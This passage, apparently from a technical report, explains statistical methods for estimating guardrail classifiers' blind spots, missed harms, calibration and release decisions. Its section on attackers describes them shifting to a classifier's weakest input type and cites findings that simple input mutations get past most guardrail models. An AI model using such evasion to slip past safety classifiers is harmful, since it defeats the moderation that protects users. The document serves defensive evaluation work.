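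The main results come from two very different datasets. One contains 1,674 windows of wrist-sensor data covering 12 activities, which the researchers divided further by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The other contains 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% in both. Pal and colleagues conclude that developers in other fields should expect similar results. They did not test the measure on guardrail classifiers or any other text classifier.

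The matching percentages are weak evidence for this conclusion because they depend on how the researchers chose the types. The five activities that the paper lists individually all have at least 122 windows, so none would be a blind spot at τ = 5 if activity alone defined the type. The researchers must have divided the 12 activities into at least 397 types for 94.9% of the windows to fall in types with four or fewer windows each. A coarser division would have given a lower figure. In a separate public dataset, the blind-spot mass rose as the researchers increased the number of types from 14 to 44 to 78.

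The hospital figure also reflects a small sample. It means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, so at most two codes appeared five times or more. With thousands of admissions, many more codes would probably appear at least five times.

### Plug-in probabilities and Good-Turing

Pal and colleagues present blind-spot mass as a Good-Turing measure, but they calculated the reported values with plug-in probabilities, P(x) = N(x)/n. These assign zero probability to any type absent from the sample. With τ = 1, the plug-in blind-spot mass is therefore always zero, however much of the input space is missing from the sample.

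Good's formulas provide an alternative. The total probability of all types that appear exactly r times is approximately (r + 1) × fᵣ₊₁ / n, where fᵣ₊₁ is the number of types that appear r + 1 times. Adding this up for every r below τ gives:

B(τ) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + … + τf_τ) / n

This is the share of the sample that belongs to types with at most τ examples, whereas the plug-in method counts only types with fewer than τ. Suppose that the 10,000 requests include 400 types that appear once, 160 that appear twice, 90 that appear three times, 60 that appear four times and 50 that appear five times. The two methods then give:

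| Threshold τ | Plug-in | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 14.8% |

The difference matters most at low thresholds. In the hospital data, the Good-Turing value at τ = 5 would be either 94.9% or 96.7%, depending on whether one of the common codes appeared exactly five times, so the choice of method has little effect on that main result.

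Missing types have a larger effect on the risk-weighted total. With plug-in probabilities, a type absent from the sample adds nothing to that total, however dangerous it is. Good-Turing estimates the combined probability of the absent types but doesn't identify them, so developers can't weight them individually. A cautious developer could give them all the highest weight. If that weight is 10 and their combined probability is 4%, they add at most 0.4 to the total.

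### The accuracy ceiling

Pal and colleagues relate blind-spot mass to accuracy as follows:

accuracy = (1 − B(τ)) × accuracy on supported types + B(τ) × accuracy on blind types

They call this a "coverage-imposed ceiling". It has the same form as the earlier calculation of deployed recall and holds for any classifier and any way of dividing the inputs, so it sets no limit until someone shows that accuracy on the blind types is low. With a blind-spot mass of 94.9%, a classifier could still reach 100% accuracy if it was right about every blind type. If its accuracy on blind types were at most 80%, its overall accuracy could be at most 81%.

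The paper reports accuracy by activity and sensor position, but not separately for supported and blind types, and the hospital analysis didn't use a classifier. The paper's results therefore don't show that errors are concentrated in the blind spots. A developer could check this for a guardrail classifier by comparing recall on types with fewer than five training examples to recall on the rest. If the two were similar, a high blind-spot mass would be little reason to collect more data.

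The measure may still help a developer choose extra tests, because breaking the total down by type shows which thinly covered types are common enough to matter. But the breakdown can include only types the developer has already defined.

### How many types are missing

The unseen mass is a share of the traffic. It doesn't reveal how many types are missing, since 4% could consist of ten types or a million. Chao's estimator gives a lower bound on the number of types:

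total types ≥ observed types + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example, f₁ is 400 and f₂ is 160, so at least about 400² / (2 × 160) = 500 types are missing. Adding the 1,200 observed types gives a total of at least about 1,700.

The formula is easiest to derive when all types are equally common. If each type appears λ times on average and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the number of types that appear once (f₁) is λ times the number that never appear (f₀), and the number that appear twice (f₂) is λ/2 times f₁. Both f₁/f₀ and 2f₂/f₁ therefore equal λ, so f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂). When some types are rarer than others, the missing ones tend to be the rarest, and there are more of them than the formula estimates, so the formula gives a lower bound.

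*STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to software testing, explains that a closely related estimator is unbiased when missing types and singletons are about equally likely to appear. Harmful requests probably don't meet this condition. Suppose there were another 10,000 types of harmful request, each making up one in 100 million requests. A sample of 10,000 requests would contain, on average, only one from these types. Chao's estimate would barely change, even though about 10,000 more types were missing.

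Schmitz and Rahmann tested a range of estimators on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals from 10,000 species. Simple methods based on the number of species that appear only once in the sample gave accurate lower bounds for several populations. But they tended to greatly underestimate the number of species when some were much rarer than others and the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the population. A sample of 10,000 requests from a popular chatbot would contain far less than 1% of its requests.

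Like Good-Turing, Chao's estimator requires independent draws from the same distribution. It estimates a lower bound, so the estimate can exceed the true number by chance.

### Overlap between datasets

Developers rarely have a random sample of traffic, but they can compare the many public safety datasets. If two teams collected types of harm independently, the less their lists overlap, the more types are probably missing from both. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

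Suppose dataset A contains 300 types, dataset B contains 200, and 120 types are in both. Dataset B found 40% of the types in A. If it also found 40% of all types, there are 200 / 0.4 = 500 in total. Together the datasets contain 380, so about 120 are missing. Chapman's version of the formula corrects a bias in small samples:

total types ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here a and b are the numbers of types in the two datasets and m is the number in both. The result is 499.

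This calculation assumes that a type's presence in A doesn't affect its chance of being in B. Safety datasets often violate this assumption because many reuse entries from older ones. If copying had raised the overlap from 120 types to 180, the estimated total would fall to 333. Together, the two datasets would contain 320 of these and appear almost complete.

Teams can also avoid one another's topics, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses a similar problem in counting citations. One search found citations by label and another by name. An author needs to give only the label or the name, so a citation found by the first search was less likely to turn up in the second.

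Even two teams that never communicate may both think of the obvious harms and miss the obscure ones. Suppose there are 200 well-known types of harm, each with a 90% chance of being in a given dataset, and 800 obscure types, each with a 10% chance. On average, each dataset contains 260 types, and 170 are in both. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 397, but the true total is 1,000. This problem seems hard to avoid with safety datasets, since many teams start from similar lists of harms.

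Researchers with three or more datasets can model some kinds of dependence between them, but they must still make an assumption that the data can't test. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When the logs lost records independently, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true number. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs could not record, 19% did. The intervals were barely wider, so analysts could not have detected the problem from the results. Theodoro concludes that analysts have to check whether the method's conditions hold by examining how the logs were produced.

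For safety datasets, that would mean tracing where the prompts came from and merging datasets with a common source. The researchers would also need one set of types for all the datasets, which they could perhaps create by clustering the prompts by meaning. If they failed to match "weapons" in one dataset with "dangerous items" in another, they would undercount the overlap and the estimate would be too high.

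Chao's bound also works with several datasets. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes its use in capture-recapture studies, where researchers count how many times they catch each animal. For safety data, f₁ would be the number of types found in exactly one dataset and f₂ the number found in exactly two. If these were 60 and 30, at least about 60 types would appear in none of the datasets. This version allows some types to be harder to find than others, but the datasets still have to be independent. Copying between datasets makes the bound too low, and deliberately avoiding types that other datasets cover can push it above the true number.

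### Why benchmarks are not random samples

Good's method requires a random sample, and the bound from McAllester and Ortiz requires independent draws from one fixed distribution. Benchmarks meet neither condition because their designers choose the topics and often aim for a similar number of prompts on each, as in WildGuardTest. A benchmark with about 40 prompts on every topic has no topic with only one prompt, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero however many topics its designers left out.

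Removing duplicates can instead raise the estimated unseen mass. If ten users send nearly the same request and a developer keeps only one copy, a common type becomes a singleton. A dataset with exactly one example of each type would have an estimated unseen mass of 100%, even if it contained every type that users send. The formula therefore mostly measures how designers selected and cleaned their prompts when it is applied to a benchmark.

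A random sample of real requests is much better, but it can still break the assumptions. One persistent user might send 50 versions of an unusual request, which would make a type that should be a singleton look well covered. Drawing at most one request per user reduces this problem, though the estimate then describes users more than requests. A sample from July also can't account for types that first appear in December.

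The estimate also depends on how the developer finds the harmful requests. If the sample includes only requests that the current classifier flagged, types that it always misses can't appear. The estimated unseen mass may then be low because the classifier misses so much. People or a separate system also need to label requests that the classifier passed.

### When attackers look for the gaps

Even a perfect random sample describes only how people behaved while the developer was collecting it. An attacker whose request is blocked can try other types of request until one gets through, then keep using that type. So a type that made up one in 100,000 harmful requests last month could be a tenth of them this month. In *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), European Commission researchers found that simple changes to the input could get past most of the 15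 guardrail models they tested.

Suppose a share α of harmful requests comes from attackers who have found the classifier's weakest type, and the rest follow the old distribution. Then:

recall = (1 − α) × average recall + α × recall on the weakest type

When recall averages 93.2% but is only 5% on the weakest type, overall recall is 84.4% if attackers send a tenth of the harmful requests, and 49.1% if they send half. The weakest type's original share of the traffic barely affects either result. Reducing the unseen mass from 4% to 1% would therefore do little to stop these attackers if the weakest type remained.

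Unseen mass is most useful for harm that arises in ordinary use, such as when a distressed user asks about self-harm in a language the developer never tested. These users aren't choosing their words to get past the classifier, so a rare type of input will usually stay rare. For harms where a single success could be very serious, such as help with a biological weapon, the developer needs to search directly for the types of input the classifier handles worst. The number of missing types then matters more than their combined probability, because each is another possible way past the classifier. Chao's formula gives only a lower bound on that number.

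## Estimating error rates on real traffic

A list of missing input types doesn't show how many errors a classifier makes in a day of actual use. Test scores are also a poor guide, because many test sets contain about as many harmful inputs as harmless ones, whereas nearly all the traffic in most products is harmless.

### What rare harm does to precision

Precision depends on prevalence, written here as π:

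precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The table applies this to a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate that receives a million inputs:

| Prevalence | Harmful inputs | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
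| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. In the last row, reviewers would read about 105 harmless inputs for each harmful one. To reach 50% precision at that prevalence, the classifier could flag only about one in every 10,500 harmless inputs.

Precision measured on a test set doesn't carry over to deployment, because it depends on how common harmful prompts are. According to the model card for *ncii guard v02*, a classifier of text requests for non-consensual intimate images, its precision is 0.951, and about one flagged prompt in twenty is a false positive. The card's figures are consistent with a test in which the classifier caught 58 of 70 harmful prompts and flagged three harmless ones. If harmful prompts were 100 times rarer relative to harmless ones, the classifier would flag about 300 harmless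 prompts for every 58 harmful ones, and its precision would be 16%.

### Why misses are harder to count

Every false alarm is a flagged input, so reviewers can estimate the number of false alarms by reading only flagged inputs. With a prevalence of one in 10,000, the classifier flags 10,094 inputs per million, and reviewers can estimate quite accurately how many of these are false alarms by reading a random 1,000. They can then divide that estimate by one million to get the approximate false-positive rate, because almost all of the million inputs are harmless.

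Only about five of the 989,906 inputs that the classifier passed are misses. A random audit of 100,000 passed inputs would find half a miss on average, and about 60% of such audits would find none.

An audit that finds nothing still sets a limit. If a share p of the passed inputs is harmful, the probability that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

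(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no harmful inputs in a random sample of n inputs that the classifier passed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of passed inputs that are harmful is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 100,000, the bound is 3 in 100,000, or about 30 misses among all 1 million passed inputs. Reviewers found 95 harmful inputs among those the classifier flagged, so recall could be as low as 95 / (95 + 30), or 76%.

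To bring the upper bound on the miss rate below 10%, reviewers would have to read about 281,000 passed inputs and find no misses. If there are five misses per million passed inputs, the chance of finding none is below 25%. Finding one would raise the upper bound on the share of passed inputs that are misses from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of inputs read, so reviewers would need a larger sample.

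The rule assumes independent random draws and reviewers who recognise every harmful input. If reviewers recognise only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3 / (0.8n). The rule also applies to false positives. A classifier that flags none of 500 harmless test prompts could have a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%. If its recall is 95% and one in 10,000 inputs is harmful, its precision could be anywhere from 1.6% to 100%.

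Small test sets also make recall estimates imprecise. The *ncii guard* card notes that with 70 harmful examples, each one changes measured recall by 1.4 percentage points. Catching 58 of the 70 gives a recall of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 90%.

### Auditing where misses are likely

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on the traffic most likely to contain them. In a stratified audit, the operator divides the passed inputs into strata and reviews a random sample from each. If stratum s contains Nₛ passed inputs, and reviewers find kₛ harmful ones among the nₛ they read, then:

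total misses ≈ Σ Nₛ × kₛ / nₛ

Suppose four of the five misses come from accounts with earlier violations, and those accounts sent 10,000 of the passed inputs. The operator reviews all 10,000, plus a random 90,000 of the others. Reviewers will find the four misses and probably not the fifth, so the estimate will usually be four. A simple random audit of 100,000 passed inputs would usually give an estimate of zero. If reviewers found one miss, the estimate would be about ten.

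Stratifying hardly improves the upper bound, though. If reviewers find nothing in 90,000 of the remaining 979,906 inputs, there could still be about 33 more misses, and recall could be as low as 72%. Stratifying is therefore better for finding misses than for proving that few remain. It also works only for strata that the operator has thought of. Harmful requests in a language the operator didn't list would be in the remainder, where reviewers read fewer than one input in ten and might not understand those they did read.

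Operators can also use the classifier's own scores, reviewing many of the inputs just below the threshold and few of those with very low scores. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weight each harmful input found by the inverse of its chance of review, cᵢ:

total misses ≈ Σ 1/cᵢ, over the harmful inputs that reviewers find

A harmful input that the classifier passed and reviewers caught counts as two misses if it had a 50% chance of review, and as 100 if it had a 1% chance. The estimated number of misses is right on average if every passed input has a known chance of review above zero and reviewers label correctly.

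The estimate from a single audit can still be far off. Suppose an operator reviews half of the passed inputs just below the threshold and 1% of the rest. The first group contains 12 harmful inputs. The second contains 50, all in a language missing from the training data, and the classifier scores them all as clearly safe. Reviewers have a 60% chance of finding none of the 50, which would make the estimate about 12 instead of 62. If they find one, it will count as 100, and the estimate will be about 112. Reviewing 5% of the second group would cut the chance of finding none to 8% but require five times as many reviews of that group. If the operator reviewed nothing below a certain score, even repeated audits would never find the harmful inputs there.

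### Reweighting a test set

Audits are slow, and an operator may already have a labelled test set with the wrong mix of inputs. If stratum s makes up a share q(s) of the harmful test items and p(s) of the harmful traffic, each harmful test item in that stratum gets the weight:

w = p(s) / q(s)

The weighted recall estimates recall in deployment if recall within each stratum is the same there as in the test data. The prevalence formula then gives precision, provided the false-positive rate is weighted the same way.

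Large weights make the estimate less reliable. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose ten of the 1,000 harmful items in a test set are long conversations, but long conversations make up 30% of harmful traffic. To match that traffic, each of the ten gets a weight of 30, and each of the others about 0.71. The effective sample size is about 105, so the test is roughly as informative about deployment as 105 items drawn at random from harmful traffic. If the test set contained no long conversations, their share of it, q(s), would be zero, and no weighting could correct for their absence.

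The operator also has to know the mix of harmful traffic. Estimating that mix from the inputs the classifier flags overstates recall, because the strata where the classifier does worst appear less common than they are. Suppose other languages make up 20% of harmful inputs, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful inputs in English and 30% in other languages. Other languages then make up only 7% of the harmful inputs it catches. Weights based on that 7% would give a recall of 90%, but the true figure is 82%.

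### Adding a second detector

Reviewers can use a second detector to look for misses among the inputs the first one passed. Suppose the second detector catches 60 of the 100 harmful inputs per million, has a 1% false-positive rate, and makes errors independently of the first. It would flag about 9,900 of the passed inputs, and reviewers would find three of the five misses by reading them all. They would have to read about 600,000 randomly chosen passed inputs to find as many on average.

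The overlap between the detectors also gives an estimate of recall, by the same capture-recapture reasoning that applies to lists of harms:

recall of the first detector ≈ harmful inputs caught by both / harmful inputs caught by the second

Here the two detectors have 57 harmful inputs in common, so the estimate is 57/60, or 95%, which matches the true recall. If the traffic also contained 50 harmful requests of a kind that neither detector recognises, the counts would not change and the estimate would still be 95%, but true recall would be 95 of 150, or 63%.

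The two detectors are likely to share blind spots if they were trained on the same public datasets. Even Kohli's nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. User complaints or evidence of what an account did later may make a better second detector than another language model, since they don't depend on the wording of the request. The estimate can also make the first detector look worse than it is if a developer built the second one specifically to catch what the first misses, because the overlap will then be small.

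### OpenAI's child-safety image classifier

Developers seldom publish measurements from real traffic. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) states that the company trained and tested its general moderation model on both production and public data, but it reports scores only for the public data. These scores, from September 2024, range from an AUPRC of 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC depends on prevalence, as precision does, so an operator can't treat these scores as estimates for its own traffic.

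OpenAI published more about a newer classifier, which detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Companies find known images by hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of images already verified as CSAM, but they need a classifier to find new images, which have no fingerprint on file. OpenAI (2026) released a model card with the classifier in November. It covers the dataset's composition, duplicate removal, and evaluations both offline (on a fixed, labelled dataset) and online (on actual uploads). According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free online-safety software, was a partner in the launch.

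The data came from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline. This gave OpenAI real examples that no public dataset could legally contain. But an image becomes a case only after a person or a tool finds and reports it. ROOST notes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of hotline reports, and that hotline figures reflect how much those companies detect and report, not how much abuse exists. Types of image that existing tools miss may therefore be scarce in the data used to test the new tool.

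In the offline evaluation, the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Even if the lower-scoring group had only 100 images, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 23 points. The tags are estimates of race, however, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The recall figures alone can't show whether the gap comes from too few training examples, poorer image quality or something else.

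For the online evaluation, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the other two figures, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

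This comparison is useful because nobody has to count the misses. Both tools received the same traffic, so the ratio of their recalls equals the ratio of the numbers of abusive images they found, which is about one. But this ratio doesn't show how high either recall is. Finding 80 abusive images would mean 80% recall if the traffic contained 100, but 40% if it contained 200. The comparison also can't reveal the racial gap if both tools miss the same images, because nobody reviews images that neither tool flags.

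ROOST says the card explains why precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on the held-out data. Prevalence is a large part of the reason. It also makes the figures from early partners hard to compare, as does the fact that they measure different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI models that generate images and video, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends partly on the company's rules for bans. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall on one kind of content.

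The card reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. It also calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the racial gap and say it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They note that other developers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. They also caution that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's police database, probably perform differently. One of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, so the assessment isn't entirely independent of the launch. This matters less because its main criticism concerns a figure that OpenAI itself published.

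### A test built from recorded failures

An operator without access to traffic can test a classifier on failures that have already happened. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They kept the 68 conversations that had credible evidence and enough published text. They then had GPT-4o redraft the chatbot's replies in each conversation to make a safe version, and edited the results themselves. This brought the total to 136 examples.

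The failures differ from the contents of most safety datasets. Misinformation was the largest category, at more than a third of incidents. Flaws in the model caused 76% of incidents, and deliberate abuse by users caused only 15%.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems on the conversations, along with three general-purpose models that they prompted to act as moderators. The table shows a selection:

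| System | Unsafe conversations caught, of 68 | Safe conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
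| GPT-4o, prompted | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The false-positive rates here differ from those in the paper, which divides the false positives by all flagged conversations instead of by the 68 safe ones. For Llama Guard, the paper reports 29%, but the correct rate is 18%. Classifiers with a rate of zero flagged none of the 68 safe conversations, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as 4.4%, which would be unworkable on ordinary traffic.

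The general-purpose models did much better partly because their prompts contained RealHarm's own ten categories, which include damage to a company's brand and replies that don't fit the conversation. A classifier built to detect hate or violence isn't designed to flag a chatbot that criticises its owner's delivery service. Many systems also couldn't process whole conversations, and none can reliably detect a false statement without a source to check it against.

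The test was also somewhat lenient toward systems that judge one message at a time. The researchers counted an unsafe conversation as caught if the system flagged any message, including the user's, but in the safe versions they checked only the chatbot's messages. A system that flagged an alarming question and ignored the answer would therefore be scored as correct on both versions.

A system with 12% recall on RealHarm wouldn't necessarily catch 12% of harmful conversations in a product, because RealHarm includes only incidents where the harmful reply reached a user, someone made it public and the text survived. Conversations that an existing guardrail blocked are absent, which makes the remaining cases harder than average for similar guardrails. Someone who asked for help with a crime and got it would have little reason to post the conversation, whereas people readily share conversations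 in which a company's chatbot swears. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards public incidents and say the dataset is too small to serve as a quantitative benchmark.

Inverse-probability weights can't correct this bias, because nobody knows the chance that a given failure becomes public, and for many failures it is zero. The collection still shows that certain failures occur in real products and that particular systems miss them. An operator could replay the cases relevant to its product and examine each miss.

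### Calibration

If a classifier's stated confidence were accurate, an operator could estimate errors without so much auditing. A calibrated classifier that passes 1,000 inputs with 99% confidence is wrong about ten of them. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, then compare confidence with accuracy in each group:

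ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × | accuracy in Bₘ − average confidence in Bₘ |

Here |Bₘ| is the number of verdicts in group m, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0, or 7.5 percentage points.

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guardrail classifiers on twelve public datasets. Some of these classifiers, such as WildGuard, normally give only a yes or no. The researchers calculated a confidence by converting the underlying language model's scores for the two answers into probabilities that add up to one.

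These are the results, in percentage points, for three classifiers on five of the seven sets of prompts, with the average over all seven:

| Classifier | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | XSTest | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 9.0 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 68.1 | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| WildGuard | 33.8 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 19.7 | 14.4 |

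WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the six classifiers tested on prompts, but the highest on the OpenAI Moderation dataset. On responses, MD-Judge had the lowest average, at 11.4 points, and Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10 poor. Llama Guard's ECE of 68.1 on HarmBench is especially worrying because HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so the classifier probably passed most of them while being nearly certain that they were safe.

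Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifiers tend to be overconfident. On WildGuardTest, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%. On jailbreak prompts, however, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9 points. If both figures come from the same prompts and labels, most of that error must be underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard was right more often than its confidence suggested. An F1 of 92.8 requires at least 86.6% of verdicts to be right, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of verdicts that are wrong, which is at most 13.4 points. Underconfidence would send too many inputs to human reviewers, which is expensive but less dangerous than confidently passing harmful inputs.

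Two simple corrections helped. Temperature scaling, which worked better for responses, divides the model's raw scores by a constant that developers choose using labelled validation data. Contextual calibration, which worked well for prompts, measures the model's bias towards one answer when the input has no content, then corrects for it. It needs no validation data.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a balanced test and gives an input a 90% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the traffic differs from the test only in prevalence, then:

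odds in deployment = odds on a balanced test × π / (1 − π)

At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the odds are only 9 to 9,999, a chance of less than 0.1%. An operator who knows the prevalence can make this correction. But a classifier can have a low ECE on real traffic and still miss harmful inputs. One that passed every input with 99.99% confidence would have an ECE of zero at this prevalence and would catch nothing. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately on harmful inputs and on important strata, because the many harmless inputs can obscure errors in the overall figure.

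### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Operators often send only low-confidence inputs to reviewers or to a larger model, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with their two thresholds. This works when errors are concentrated among the uncertain cases, but errors on unfamiliar inputs often aren't. On agent traces, for example, the smallest Qwen3Guard's confidence predicted its accuracy very poorly.

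A logistic regression probe shows how this can happen. It converts its weighted sum of features, z, into a probability with this formula:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the probe has learned to detect harmful requests from features common in English ones, and z is −6 when none of these features is present. A harmful request in an unfamiliar language may have none of them, so the probe would give it a 0.2% chance of being harmful. The formula has no term for how much the input resembles the training data, so the probe would be as confident that this request is harmless as it would be for an ordinary recipe with none of these features.

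Temperature scaling doesn't fix this. Dividing z by 2 would raise the estimate to 4.7%, but it would also halve every other total and leave the inputs in the same order. In a review queue sorted by uncertainty, the request in the unfamiliar language would still come after all the borderline English ones. Choosing the constant on data without that language makes the problem harder to notice, because the confidence then looks well calibrated on everything the developer has checked.

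A separate detector could measure how far each input is from the training data, for example by comparing embeddings. But a distant input isn't always misclassified, since LEG handled three of its four unseen topics well, and an unfamiliar harm written in a familiar style may not look distant. Operators who use confidence to choose what people review should therefore also have people review a random sample of the inputs that the classifier passed with high confidence.

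## Deciding whether to collect more data or test further before release

Before release, a developer may have test scores for some strata, too few examples to judge others, and none for the rest. Collecting more training data for all of them would be slow and often wouldn't help. The developer can also collect more test data, change the threshold or the policy, or release the classifier for fewer uses.

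### Matching the response to the finding

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| People who apply the deployment's policy disagree with the labels behind the "errors" | Correct the labels or rewrite the policy |
| The stratum has no test examples, or too few to judge | More test data |
| The classifier ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones but flags too few of them | A lower threshold |
| Recall is clearly too low at every threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate | More training data |
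| The problem can't be fixed in time, and the product can do without the stratum | A narrower release |

Checking the labels first makes sense because wrong labels can make every other finding misleading. Trying other thresholds takes much less effort than retraining. In Fomin's experiments, a better threshold would have helped a lot on BIPIA but hardly at all on Jayavibhav, so only Jayavibhav clearly needed different training data. That data has to include new kinds of examples, since reweighting the existing ones recovered almost none of the lost performance.

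Setting a new threshold requires labelled data that resembles the deployment. Pham and colleagues used generated data to choose a confidence threshold at which their classifier, UniGuard, would decide at least 80% of cases and send the rest to reviewers. On the agent traces in ATBench, it decided only 73%. A version trained without their calibration method decided 34%, which would have left reviewers with about two-thirds of the cases instead of the planned 20% or less.

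A narrower release leaves out the strata where the developer lacks good test results. The company in the earlier example had good results on single English requests, poor results on long English conversations and no tests in other languages. It could launch with only short English conversations. The product would then have to enforce those limits, and a language detector that mistakes Malay for English would let untested inputs through.

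### A release rule with three outcomes

Suppose the company requires a recall of at least 90% in every stratum, with 95% confidence. If the classifier catches k of n harmful test inputs, the exact lower bound on recall is the value L at which catching k or more would have a probability of 5%. The upper bound U is the value at which catching k or fewer would have that probability. A spreadsheet can calculate both:

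L = BETA.INV(0.05, k, n − k + 1)

U = BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k)

The stratum passes if L is at least 90% and fails if U is below 90%. Otherwise, the company needs more test data.

| Harmful inputs caught | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72% | 86% | Fails: improve the classifier |
| 95 of 100 | 89.8% | 98.0% | Unclear: test further |
| 190 of 200 | 91.7% | 97.3% | Passes |

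Further testing is unnecessary in the first row, because if recall were really 90%, the chance of 20 or more misses in 100 would be about 0.2%. In the second row, the classifier would have passed if it had caught one more example, and it may well be good enough. Collecting training data could therefore mean months of unnecessary work.

The rule is hard to satisfy with small test sets. A stratum with fewer than 29 harmful examples can't pass even if the classifier catches them all. LEG, trained on all of WildGuardMix, would not pass on any of the four topics in Islam and Surdeanu's experiment. It would fail on copyright (24 of 31 harmful examples caught) and fraud (49 of 60), where the upper bounds are about 89%. Misinformation (43 of 44) and violence (39 of 40) would need more testing because their lower bounds are 89.7% and 88.7%.

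A classifier with a true recall of 95% has only a 44% chance of passing with 100 test inputs and an 80% chance with 200. The company should therefore choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding inputs until the stratum passes, a classifier with a true recall of exactly 90% gets several chances to pass by luck. Its chance of passing is just below 5% if the company checks after 100 and 200 inputs, but rises above 5% if the company checks again after 300.

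These bounds account only for sampling error. If the test inputs are easier than those in deployment, the stratum can pass even though the classifier's recall on it in deployment is much lower.

### Checking many strata at once

A classifier tested on 20 strata can score too high or too low by chance on any of them. How much this matters depends on how the company uses the results.

If the company releases the classifier only when every stratum passes, it doesn't need a stricter confidence level, because a classifier with one weak stratum can be released only if that stratum passes by luck, which has a probability of at most 5%. The bigger risk is holding back a good classifier. If true recall is 95% in all 20 strata and each has 200 test inputs, the chance that every stratum passes is only about 1%. Using 450 inputs per stratum raises that chance to roughly 85%, but requires 9,000 harmful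 test inputs in total.

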